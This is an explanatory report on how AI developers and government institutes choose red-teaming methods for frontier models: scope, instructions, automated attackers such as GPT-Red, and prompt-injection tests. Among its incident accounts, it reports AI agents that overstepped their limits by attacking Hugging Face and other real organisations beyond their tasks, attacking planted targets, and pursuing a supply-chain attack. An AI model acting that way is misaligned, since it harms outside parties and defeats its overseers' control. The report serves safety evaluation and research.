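# How AI developers and government institutes choose red-teaming approaches for frontier models

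## What red teaming is and which choices it involves

Red teaming is adversarial testing of an AI model or system to find harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects misuse or unauthorised action, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or banning an account. Developers red-team their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) before release and sometimes continue afterwards. They publish some of their findings in a system card, the document that accompanies a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards.

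Much of red teaming involves searching for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak is the most useful kind for an attacker because it works on many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Other testers try prompt injection, placing hostile instructions in a web page or a tool's output for the model to read. Others give the model a task that it could finish more easily by taking an unauthorised action.

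The white paper *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) sorts red teaming by who or what produces the attacks. In manual red teaming, people write the prompts and judge the outputs. In automated red teaming, AI models or templates generate the attacks, and another model sometimes grades the results. In mixed campaigns, people write a small set of prompts and a model generates more from them. The paper also distinguishes internal teams, who work for the developer, from external ones. In one of its examples, external testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators found that "visual synonyms", harmless words for things that look like the forbidden ones, got past the defences against sexual images. OpenAI strengthened those defences before it deployed the system.

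### Benchmarks, capability evaluations and expert probing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that models' results can be compared. HealthBench Professional, for example, tests models on clinicians' work, and nobody in the test tries to make the model fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 64.7 points on it and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.5.

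A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, often with the safeguards off. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) spent five months building one such test, a simulated company network that the model itself tries to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the public product's guardrails against cyberattacks succeeded in all 12 attempts.

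In expert probing, specialists try a model on problems from their own field and judge how useful it is. For two releases in 2025, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to devise biological scenarios and work through them with a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer any request. The experts then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

The boundary between red teaming and benchmarking is blurred, mostly because old attacks make convenient benchmarks. For the Astra system card, OpenAI had attacker models write jailbreaks against earlier GPT models, then ran every model on a fixed set of the results. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra. OpenAI calls this expected, since the prompts were made to beat the older models. A gain on such a set shows that the new model resists old attacks, but an attacker who studies Astra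 itself can try new ones. OpenAI partly allows for this. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and a separate test uses attackers that adapt to Astra's answers.

### Two scopes for one word

OpenAI has used "red teaming" in both a broad and a narrow sense. In the company's November 2024 white paper, Ahmad and colleagues cite the definition in a 2023 US executive order, which covers "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" as well as misuse. The first purpose they list is discovering novel risks. They give the example of GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. Testers found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice, though no one had intended it to.

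A year later, OpenAI defined red teaming more narrowly. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides most outside work into independent evaluations, reviews of methodology and expert probing. It distinguishes probing from red teaming, which "aims to stress test specific safeguards". OpenAI's programme still includes open-ended searches for problems, but the post classes them as independent evaluations, in which outside organisations apply their own methods.

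Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps to the wide sense of "red teaming". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "third-party expert red teaming" among its sources of evidence on whether a model's capabilities cross the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk. A virologist who spends a week finding out what a helpful-only model knows is therefore plausibly a red teamer in Anthropic's terms and an expert prober in OpenAI's 2025 terms.

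The distinction between narrow and broad red teaming matters because developers don't know in advance every way a model can fail. A team can stress-test a specific safeguard only if someone has already thought of the harm and built the safeguard. With that narrow brief, a team testing GPT-4o could have spent all its time attacking refusals and had little reason to report an odd change of voice. Narrow testing does have the advantage of producing numbers. In OpenAI's adaptive jailbreak test, a model counts as successful at a given number of attempts only if it withstands every one of them, which yields a curve to compare across models. A week of looking for surprises yields no such curve, and it is hard to say when the search is finished. Both kinds of work seem necessary. But "external experts red-teamed the model" can describe either, so an outside reader can't tell from that statement alone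 whether anyone looked for failures that hadn't already been identified.

### The choices and the people who make them

The planners of a red-teaming campaign choose which harms and failure modes to target, how to attack, who does the testing, what access the testers get, and how much time and computing power they can use. A failure mode is a particular way in which a model or its safeguards go wrong. Ahmad and colleagues describe a similar sequence. Planners first pick testers to fit the goals and the threat models, which are statements of who might cause which harm, by what route, and what currently stops them. They then decide which versions of the model to test, write instructions and build interfaces, and finally turn the findings into repeatable evaluations. The sequence has no separate step for deciding how long the testing lasts, although testers given a month may break a safeguard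 that they could not break in an afternoon.

The choices constrain one another. When UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, its team combined AI red teamers with biosecurity specialists. Without the specialists, the team might have extracted an answer without being able to tell whether it was dangerous. OpenAI also gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards and access to the chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it answers) of its internal safety monitors, so that the testers could find weak points faster. Without that access, the team would have needed more time or found fewer weak points.

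Developers' internal teams usually choose first because, according to Ahmad and colleagues, they see the early test results and know what the developer expects the model to be good at. They also do much of the testing. Anthropic ran most of its Opus 5 evaluations in-house, and it uses crowd workers from data-work platforms for adversarial testing and other tasks. Developers also use specialist firms for particular jobs. Gray Swan, which builds automated red-teaming tools, tested GPT-6.2 Astra for prompt injection, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes an evaluation by the firm Irregular in which Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used software. Individual scientists and other experts take part under their own names or on panels. In November 2026 OpenAI added a closer arrangement, under which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR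 and Transluce will assess its models and safeguards from a secure on-site environment (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

Two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), appear repeatedly in these accounts. They depend on developers for access, but a government can also affect when a model is released. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. The public release followed on 9 July.

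### Layers of safeguards

A person who types a dangerous request into a commercial chatbot faces several defences. The model may refuse because its developer trained it to. A classifier, a separate model that labels inputs, outputs or internal activity as harmful or harmless, may block the request or cut off the answer. Account enforcement, in which the company bans a user after noticing a pattern of attempts, works more slowly. Anthropic's list of protections for Opus 5 against chemical and biological misuse also includes a bug bounty (payment to outsiders who report weaknesses), rapid responses to new jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes the company's safeguards as barriers along a chain of steps, all of which an attacker must complete to do severe harm.

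How much protection the layers provide together depends on whether the same attacks get past all of them. Suppose that, tested separately, the model fails to refuse one attack in ten and the classifier misses one harmful answer in ten. If the two failures are unrelated, one attack in a hundred succeeds. If the disguise that gets an attack past the model also gets the answer past the classifier, about one in ten succeeds. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the layers together, but testing only the full stack doesn't show which layer is stopping the attacks. UK AISI could do some of both kinds of testing on OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards because OpenAI let it switch off selected mitigations and enforcement during the tests.

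A model and the deployed system built around it can give quite different results. OpenAI ran the Astra card's jailbreak tests on the model without its production safeguards, and the card says that they measure one layer. In separate workplace tests, OpenAI set models to work in simulated email, sales and project-management software and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases. It then repeated the tests with a confirmation policy, an instruction that tells the model when to stop and ask the user. The rate of bad outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Sol's rate was more than five times Astra's without the policy and less than three times Astra's with it, and users get the policy by default. Astra's rate of leaking data rose slightly with the policy, from 4.3% to 4.5%.

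Comparisons across releases need the same care. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports on attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which a rival could use to train a copy with weaker safeguards. The attacks worked an average of 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. The system improved greatly, but the model and the safeguards changed together, so we can't tell from these figures which change was responsible.

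Developers may also change a model in response to testing. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early testing, according to Infobae, and OpenAI then adjusted when they refuse, so the early scores do not exactly describe the released models.

### What system cards disclose

System cards are the main public record of these choices. The table sets out what two cards from the summer of 2026 disclose.

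| Choice | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September) | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Jailbreaks for biological, violent and cyber requests; prompt injection; circumvention of restrictions; deception of users | Chemical and biological weapons; cyber misuse; malicious use of agents; prompt injection; misaligned behaviour |
| Method | Fixed attack sets; adaptive attackers over several turns; automated and human red teaming | Automated evaluations; adaptive attackers; external red teaming; automated behavioural audit |
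| Testers | OpenAI, Gray Swan, UK AISI, Apollo Research | Mostly Anthropic; UK AISI and other external testers |
| Access | Jailbreak tests without production safeguards; Gray Swan's test with safeguards enabled | Final version with safeguards unless stated; helpful-only version for influence campaigns |
| Time and compute | Number of attempts, up to 15 per scenario in Gray Swan's test | Stage of testing: several versions during training, then the release candidate |

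Both companies have since released newer models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November and GPT-6.2 to 17 November. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the GPT-6.2 card includes outside evaluations by SecureBio, Sequitur Research, UK AISI and Irregular.

The entries in the row on time and compute are the least comparable. Fifteen attempts per scenario measures how persistent the simulated attacker was, not how many days Gray Swan had with the model.

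A developer may have made a choice carefully even if its card leaves that choice out. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September and revised it on 9 September to clarify, among other things, which alignment tests it had built after training ended. Only the card's description of those tests changed between the two dates. Contracts can also prevent outside testers' work from being disclosed. OpenAI's published terms for pre-deployment assessors require testers to get the company's written approval before publishing research, and they treat outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A long list of tests in a card also does not prove that any of them was thorough enough.

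### A plan made before the failures are known

Planners must make all of these choices before anyone knows which failures the tests need to catch. Ahmad and colleagues suggest setting priorities by where the developer expects new capabilities, where earlier policies ran into trouble and how people will probably use the product. These guides are sensible, but each extrapolates from what the developer already knows or expects.

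Extensive red teaming for one risk can miss another, as events in the summer of 2026 showed. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI called its safeguard testing more intensive than for any earlier release and reported an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. That search concerned people who try to get harmful help from a model. In its August 2026 incident report, OpenAI concluded that a swarm of its own agents had likely attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July, days after the public release. The incident centered on hard problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. More hours of jailbreak search would probably not have revealed that agents stuck on such a problem might attack systems outside the exercise.

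OpenAI then built a test for this failure. It took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted extra targets in the surrounding test infrastructure, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards and at its highest reasoning effort, mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of runs. The behaviour was therefore common when OpenAI tested for it directly, at least on problems chosen for their difficulty. Astra never attacked the planted targets. OpenAI cautions that this result comes from two planted services in unusually hard exercises and gives limited evidence about how Astra would treat other boundaries.

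## Deciding what to test for

OpenAI could plant targets for Astra to attack because its agents had already attacked real ones. Planners usually have no such incident to copy before a release, so they start from a threat model and work out which tests would show whether the harm it describes is realistic.

### From a threat model to a test plan

Ahmad and colleagues use "threat modeling" to mean identifying, analysing and ranking possible risks before red teaming begins. OpenAI's internal staff generally make the first ranking, based on early evaluation results, past policy problems and likely uses. For example, if an early version of a model wrote much better code than its predecessor, cybersecurity would rank higher.

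Ideally, planners then set a motivating question for each area on the list, which the paper puts in general form as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" In cybersecurity, they ask whether the model could help someone find and exploit software flaws or write phishing messages aimed at particular people. They also ask whether it would make an attack faster or cheaper, or make one possible for someone with less expertise. In medicine and law, they ask whether the model has become overconfident or invents more citations. These failures can harm an ordinary user who believes the answer, even if nobody attacks the model, so testers have to ask what such a user would ask.

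An early UK AISI project shows how such a question becomes a set of tests. The project examined whether language models make it easier for a novice to carry out a cyberattack. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes how experts at the security firm Trail of Bits divided an attack into stages and then tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or getting stolen data out. They compared models' performance on each task with that of experts, and concluded that models might help novices with a limited number of tasks. The project did not measure how well people do the same tasks without a model, so it couldn't show directly how much a model added.

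OpenAI treats its internal list of areas to test as a first draft. Outside experts can make an area more specific or add new ones, based on what they already know or what they find while testing. Ahmad and colleagues mention regional politics, cultural context, law and medicine as subjects on which outsiders know things that a developer's staff may not. These experts can correct the initial ranking only to a limited extent, because planners choose them partly to fit it. A developer that ranks biology first will invite biologists, who are more likely to notice a missing biological risk than a missing financial one.

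OpenAI's priorities for two systems from 2023 show how much the choice of what to test for depends on the product. For GPT-4, which produced text, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous capabilities and power-seeking (a model's attempts to gain resources or influence). For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people. It chose testers with different backgrounds for each system. Neither list would have suited the other product, since an image generator is of little use in planning a cyberattack and a text model cannot fake a photograph. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 also found a problem outside its list of priorities, gaps in the safeguards against self-harm imagery.

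Where planners trust an existing benchmark or evaluation, they can use it and save human testers for areas that have no good test. Testers may also find worrying behaviour that no OpenAI policy covers, and the company then has to decide whether to write a new policy or change how it wants the model to behave.

### How government institutes set their scope

A government institute has a public remit and must choose which of many companies' models to test. In February 2024, three months after its launch, UK AISI had about two dozen researchers and said it could not evaluate every released model. It chose models by estimating how likely they were to have harmful capabilities, based on the computing power used in training and how accessible the model would be. It described these measures as proxies that it hoped to improve on.

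AISI chose domains where the risks were "both significant and plausible" and where it had the expertise in-house or through a partner. Its first list contained chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, effects on individuals and society, autonomous systems, and the strength of safeguards. Requiring expertise is sensible, since a test by people who don't understand the subject is worth little, but it can also keep a serious risk off the list until AISI finds someone to study it. AISI acknowledged other risks and said it would build the capacity to work on them.

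Within a domain, AISI planned to start with automated question sets, which are broad but shallow, and use the results to decide where its red teamers should focus. This resembles OpenAI's use of early evaluation results, and neither approach gives early warning of a capability that nobody has written questions about.

The scope has since moved towards agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) lists cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, safeguards and autonomous systems as the subjects of the institute's April 2024 tests, and names agents as the likely next concern. By 2026, AISI was publishing tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, cheat in evaluations or break out of the closed environments in which testers run them. It also continued to study some social harms after replacing "Safety" with "Security"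 in its name in February 2025. In 2026 it published studies of flattery by chatbots and of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked.

AISI's choice of models also reflects the accessibility criterion. It tests leading commercial models, such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but also open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A weaker model can still be worth testing if its users can remove the safeguards. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of the open-weight model Kimi K3 and found that they trailed those of the leading closed US models. A separate AISI comparison found that two other recent open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

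Incidents also affect the scope of testing. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on. In September it reported a new, simulated evaluation of the same behaviour in GPT-6 Astra. AISI was already studying unwanted behaviour by agents, so the incident probably made existing work more specific. But AISI is very unlikely to have chosen this particular attack so soon without the incident.

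CAISI has a narrower remit, centred on national security. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from its parent agency NIST, announces May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover evaluations before and after release, and other research. NIST also wants them to give the government a clear view of international competition in AI, which is a different purpose from finding dangerous behaviour. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

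A change of government can change what an institute looks for, even when the models are the same. CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

Within each domain, testers also choose what kinds of question to ask. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI developed with the centre. According to Scale, earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. DualChem asks realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially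 dual-use. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but they didn't find that pattern. Neither result could have come from a benchmark made only of openly harmful requests.

In June 2026 the US government added a second route into testing. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed several departments to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model exceeds a set threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Because the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, a model with alarming capabilities in biology but mediocre hacking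 ability would not qualify, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

Outsiders can't check how well this works. Wang reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) that the White House finished the voluntary framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the testing metrics or a start date. The framework was still not public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. The order divides the work of building the benchmark among three departments, but gives the director the final decision on which models it covers. Liu proposes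 that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, act as third-party assessors.

There is a good reason to keep some of this secret. UK AISI also withholds the details of its methods to stop anyone from manipulating the results, and a model trained on the test questions can score well on them without being safe. This is a much stronger reason to hide the questions than to hide which kinds of harm the government tests for, since developers and the public could know the kinds of harm without being able to cheat.

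CAISI's current priorities are also becoming harder to follow. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. If it applies a condition similar to AISI's on expertise, its budget limits its scope as much as its mandate does.

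### Open-ended and structured instructions

Once planners have set a scope, they have to explain it to the testers. When OpenAI wants to find new risks, it often gives red teamers open-ended instructions. For more structured work, it may name the domains and threat models in advance and ask for findings in a set format. The software testers use also affects how freely they explore. Ahmad and colleagues note that an ordinary chat window encourages exploration, while a data-labelling screen directs testers to specific tasks and produces tidier data.

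It isn't obvious whether testers find more with specific or open-ended instructions. Knowing exactly what to look for saves them time but may cause them to miss everything else, while testers with no guidance may not know enough about the system to find anything interesting. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much the instructions matter.

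The researchers first compared the instructions for 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, without reanalysing the results. The instructions differed along thirteen dimensions, including length, how specific the risk was, whether there were examples, what testers could and could not do, and how long they had. One exercise told people to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single risk and divided it into subcategories. Instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two exercises could nominally test the same system for the same harm but ask testers to do almost entirely different things.

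The researchers then ran a simulation in which AI models carried out all the attacks. They took five instruction texts from real exercises with human testers, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and UK AISI. A language model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, physical and psychological) and at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broad version named only physical harm, the intermediate one named loss of life, and the specific one named instructions for making a particular poison.

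This gave 45 sets of instructions. An attacker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them with a standard automated method. The team ran every attack against five open-weight models, and 20,812 of the 22,500 runs produced usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the answers on a ten-point scale, with six or more counted as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
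|---|---|
| How precisely they named the harm | Broad 18.3%; intermediate 16.1%; specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%; medium 14.9%; long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%; without 14.4% |
| Explicit definitions of harm | With 15.1%; without 18.7% |

The average in the first row is misleading for planners because it seems to favor either vague or very precise instructions. Only psychological harm had that pattern, with success rates of 20.7%, 16.0% and 22.7% from broad to specific. For the other two harms, success rates fell as instructions became more precise, from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. Against GLM-5.2, the best-defended model, 13.9% of the attacks from broad instructions on physical harm succeeded, compared with only about 5% of the others. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm triggers the model's refusals,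 while vaguer requests avoid them.

The differences for examples and definitions are larger. Instructions with worked examples produced 50% more successes than those without, while instructions with definitions produced fewer than those without. An example may give the attacker something to imitate, whereas a definition may remind the attacker or the target of what it should refuse. The result for length is less clear than the table suggests. Long instructions did slightly better than short ones in the raw figures, but short ones did better once the researchers adjusted for the other factors.

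Feffer and colleagues compared how much an attack's success depended on the kind of harm it named and on the model it targeted. A typical difference between target models (one standard deviation) multiplied the odds of success by about 1.31, and a typical difference between kinds of harm multiplied them by about 1.24. These differences would raise a starting success rate of 17% to roughly 21% and 20%, respectively. The kind of harm planners asked about therefore mattered nearly as much as the model they tested, but neither had a large effect. The four properties in the table explained about 6% of the variation in outcomes, and adding the kind of harm, the original text and the target model raised this to about 10%.

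The results on examples and definitions are less secure than those on the kind of harm and the level of detail. The researchers controlled harm and detail directly, but examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so any other difference between those texts could explain their apparent effects. The findings on length are also probably less certain than their significance levels imply, because each of the 45 sets of instructions produced more than 400 scored attacks on average, and the statistical model has no term for what attacks from the same set have in common.

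No humans took part, and one judge model scored everything. The main patterns recurred when the team used an unnamed frontier model as the attacker and, separately, as the target. They are therefore less likely to have resulted from using one weak attacker, but people may respond to instructions quite differently than models do.

The study doesn't settle whether open-ended instructions are better, because even the broadest of its 45 versions named a kind of harm. The study also counted successes without weighing how serious or surprising they were. Testers asked to target a particular poison may get fewer successes but learn more from one of them than from ten vague answers about physical harm. The more useful conclusion for a planner is that success rates from campaigns with different instructions are not comparable. Feffer and colleagues want testers to disclose their instructions or, where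 the text could help an attacker, to describe them along the thirteen dimensions.

### Criticisms of narrow scope

If a red-teaming exercise mostly finds the harms its instructions mention, its results depend on what the people who commissioned it were already worried about. Feffer and colleagues also conclude that finding few harms in a domain is evidence about the instructions as well as the model. Feffer and another group of co-authors had already raised this concern in a 2024 survey of the field, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* They argued that red teaming lacked structure and standards, and offered a list of questions for planners to answer and document.

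Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming began as a way to challenge an organisation's assumptions and has shrunk, in AI, to a search for flaws in models. One of their historical examples is a unit that Israeli intelligence created after the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue against the prevailing view. Before the war, analysts had wrongly agreed that Arab troop movements posed no threat. By contrast, an AI red team that looks for harms on a list supplied by the developer takes the developer's view of the dangers as given.

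Majumdar and colleagues also think that testers give too little attention to the system around a model. They would add "macro-level" red teaming to the usual tests of the model and apply it at seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. During development, it would examine outside software that an attacker could tamper with. After release, it would check whether the staff who monitor the system get so many false alarms that they start to ignore alarms, a problem that no number of jailbreaks would reveal.

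The incident described in the previous section, in which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a hacking exercise, supports the criticism, because the danger came from the combination of a capable model, a very hard task and a test environment with a way out. But *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* offers arguments and proposals, with no comparison showing that teams with the wider brief find more of the failures that matter. It acknowledges that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to AI and that its plan would be hard to coordinate. A team with a few weeks before a launch also can't examine seven stages of a system's life in any depth.

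The usual defence of a narrower scope is that severe harms must come first. UK AISI said it chose chemical, biological and cyber misuse because of the large-scale harm they could do. OpenAI also aimed its GPT-5.6 safeguards at severe harm. In OpenAI's white paper, Ahmad and colleagues add that expert red teaming takes a lot of time and money, so human testers should work where they add the most value. The case for putting severe harms first seems sound, though incomplete. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon could do irreversible damage before anyone notices, whereas a company can often correct a common, minor fault after users complain.

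Users can't complain about a fault they can't see, though. For a demonstration at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, AISI invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend careers. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian instead. Either suggestion looks reasonable to the teenager who receives it, and the bias appears only when someone compares many answers.

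The severity argument is also a poor reason to test models alone, because severe harm can come from the surrounding system. AISI said in its 2024 progress report that many risks would come from how people deploy a model rather than from the model itself. It responded at the time with a programme to make society more resilient. By July 2026, it was also red-teaming the internal monitors that frontier AI companies use to watch their own systems. This is much narrower than what Majumdar and colleagues propose, but it does test part of the surrounding system.

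## Choosing attack methods

Once planners know which harms to look for, they must decide who or what will write the attacks. OpenAI relied mostly on people at first, including the outside experts who tested its DALL-E 2 image generator in early 2022. By 2024, when it published *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, the company was using manual, automated and mixed methods, which have different strengths.

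### People, models or both

Human testers are better than automated methods at finding problems that nobody has listed. But their exercises are slow and, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), yield too few attacks to train a model on. Developers use attacks for training as well as testing. Finding one serious weakness makes a test useful, but a model trained on that one example may learn to resist little else.

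In 2024, OpenAI wrote that automated red-teaming methods easily produced many attacks but struggled to produce varied ones. The methods often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work.

Anthropic's outside tests of Claude Opus 5's cyber safeguards offer a small comparison of human and automated attackers. Human testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours on a set of harmful example tasks and got the model to complete one. Human testers at 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and got none completed. Automated attackers from Gray Swan and 10a Labs also got none completed, so testing with them alone would have found no successes. One task is weak evidence, though, and Anthropic doesn't expect the successful approach to carry over to other tasks.

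Published accounts usually explain the choice of method by its cost or by how much the developer expects to learn from it. Anthropic ran only automated chemical and biological evaluations on Claude Sonnet 5, with no expert red teaming, because the model did not advance the capability frontier. This seems reasonable as long as the automated tests would reveal an unexpected strength in biology. OpenAI hired outside people to test its o1 models in 2024 for jailbreaks, the planning of real-world attacks, natural science and AI research. It also trained an automated attacker to test the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) presents this as a way to find and fix weaknesses before criminals use them.

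| | Manual | Automated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds well | Harms nobody has listed; problems that take expertise to recognise | Variants of known attacks; weaknesses that take many tries | Variants of whatever people have found |
| Tends to miss | Rare failures that need thousands of attempts | Harms outside its goals and scoring rules | Problems the human testers never came across |
| Main cost | Experts' time | Computing power, and building the test environments | Some of both |
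| Example of its use | o1's external campaign | Sonnet 5's biology tests; the Atlas agent | Jailbreak tests based on internal red teaming |

### How an automated attacker works

Most automated red teaming follows the same loop:

1. The planners give an attacker model a goal and tell it what it may control, such as the user's messages or the text of one web page.
2. The attacker proposes an attack.
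3. The target model answers, or acts if it is an agent.
4. A judge, which may be another model or an ordinary program, scores the result.
5. The attacker uses the score and the target's response to write a better attack, and the loop repeats until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

One way an attacker can improve is by keeping its earlier attempts in view and revising them, which requires no training. Anthropic's internal cyber test of Opus 5 uses this approach. Anthropic instructs a helpful-only model to behave like a human red teamer and gives it up to 400 calls to the target. The model learns when the safeguards have blocked it, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A program then checks whether the attack achieved its goal inside a closed test environment. The success rate against Opus 5 was very low, similar to the rate for Claude Fable 5.

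Alternatively, developers can train the attacker, so that what it learns from one target carries over to the next. They do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results to make the behaviour that produced them more likely.

Even an untrained attacker does better when it can revise its attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gave an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries to a target, and compared separate attempts with attempts where the attacker could see each result before trying again. Seeing the results let it break more scenarios with the same number of queries, and this advantage grew as the number of queries increased.

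Training an attacker model needs more care because the model will exploit any gap in the reward. An attacker rewarded only for success may find one attack that works and repeat it. In research published in 2024, OpenAI therefore added a reward for attacks that differed from earlier ones. An attacker may also earn a reward by changing something that no real attacker could reach, such as the format of the target's search tool. Wallace and colleagues give such attacks a reward of zero.

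### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, its strongest automated attacker at the time. The company trained it from GPT-5.5 with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a production GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run.

OpenAI used self-play, in which an attacker, GPT-Red, and its target models train against each other. A target starts on an ordinary task in an area such as web research, email or coding. At a chosen point, GPT-Red may change one thing the target is about to read, such as a search result or a file. It can try drafts on the target before submitting a final attack. GPT-Red earns a reward if the target carries out the hostile goal, and the target earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes its original task. The target has to finish the task because it could otherwise protect itself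 by doing nothing.

As the targets learn to resist one approach, the attacker has to find another. In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip each time this happened. They also found that an attacker with a single opponent often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When they trained an attacker against nine models, the attacks that beat one model didn't always beat the others, which suggests that the attacker was searching for weaknesses specific to each model.

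OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a 2025 competition in indirect prompt injection, where the attack is placed in material that an agent reads. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, and people in 13%. GPT-Red's training explains only part of this gap. Wallace and colleagues report that an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it couldn't practise on the target and significantly better when it could, though still not as well as GPT-Red.

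OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. On ten separate data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones, but on the harder ones it stopped making progress while GPT-Red continued.

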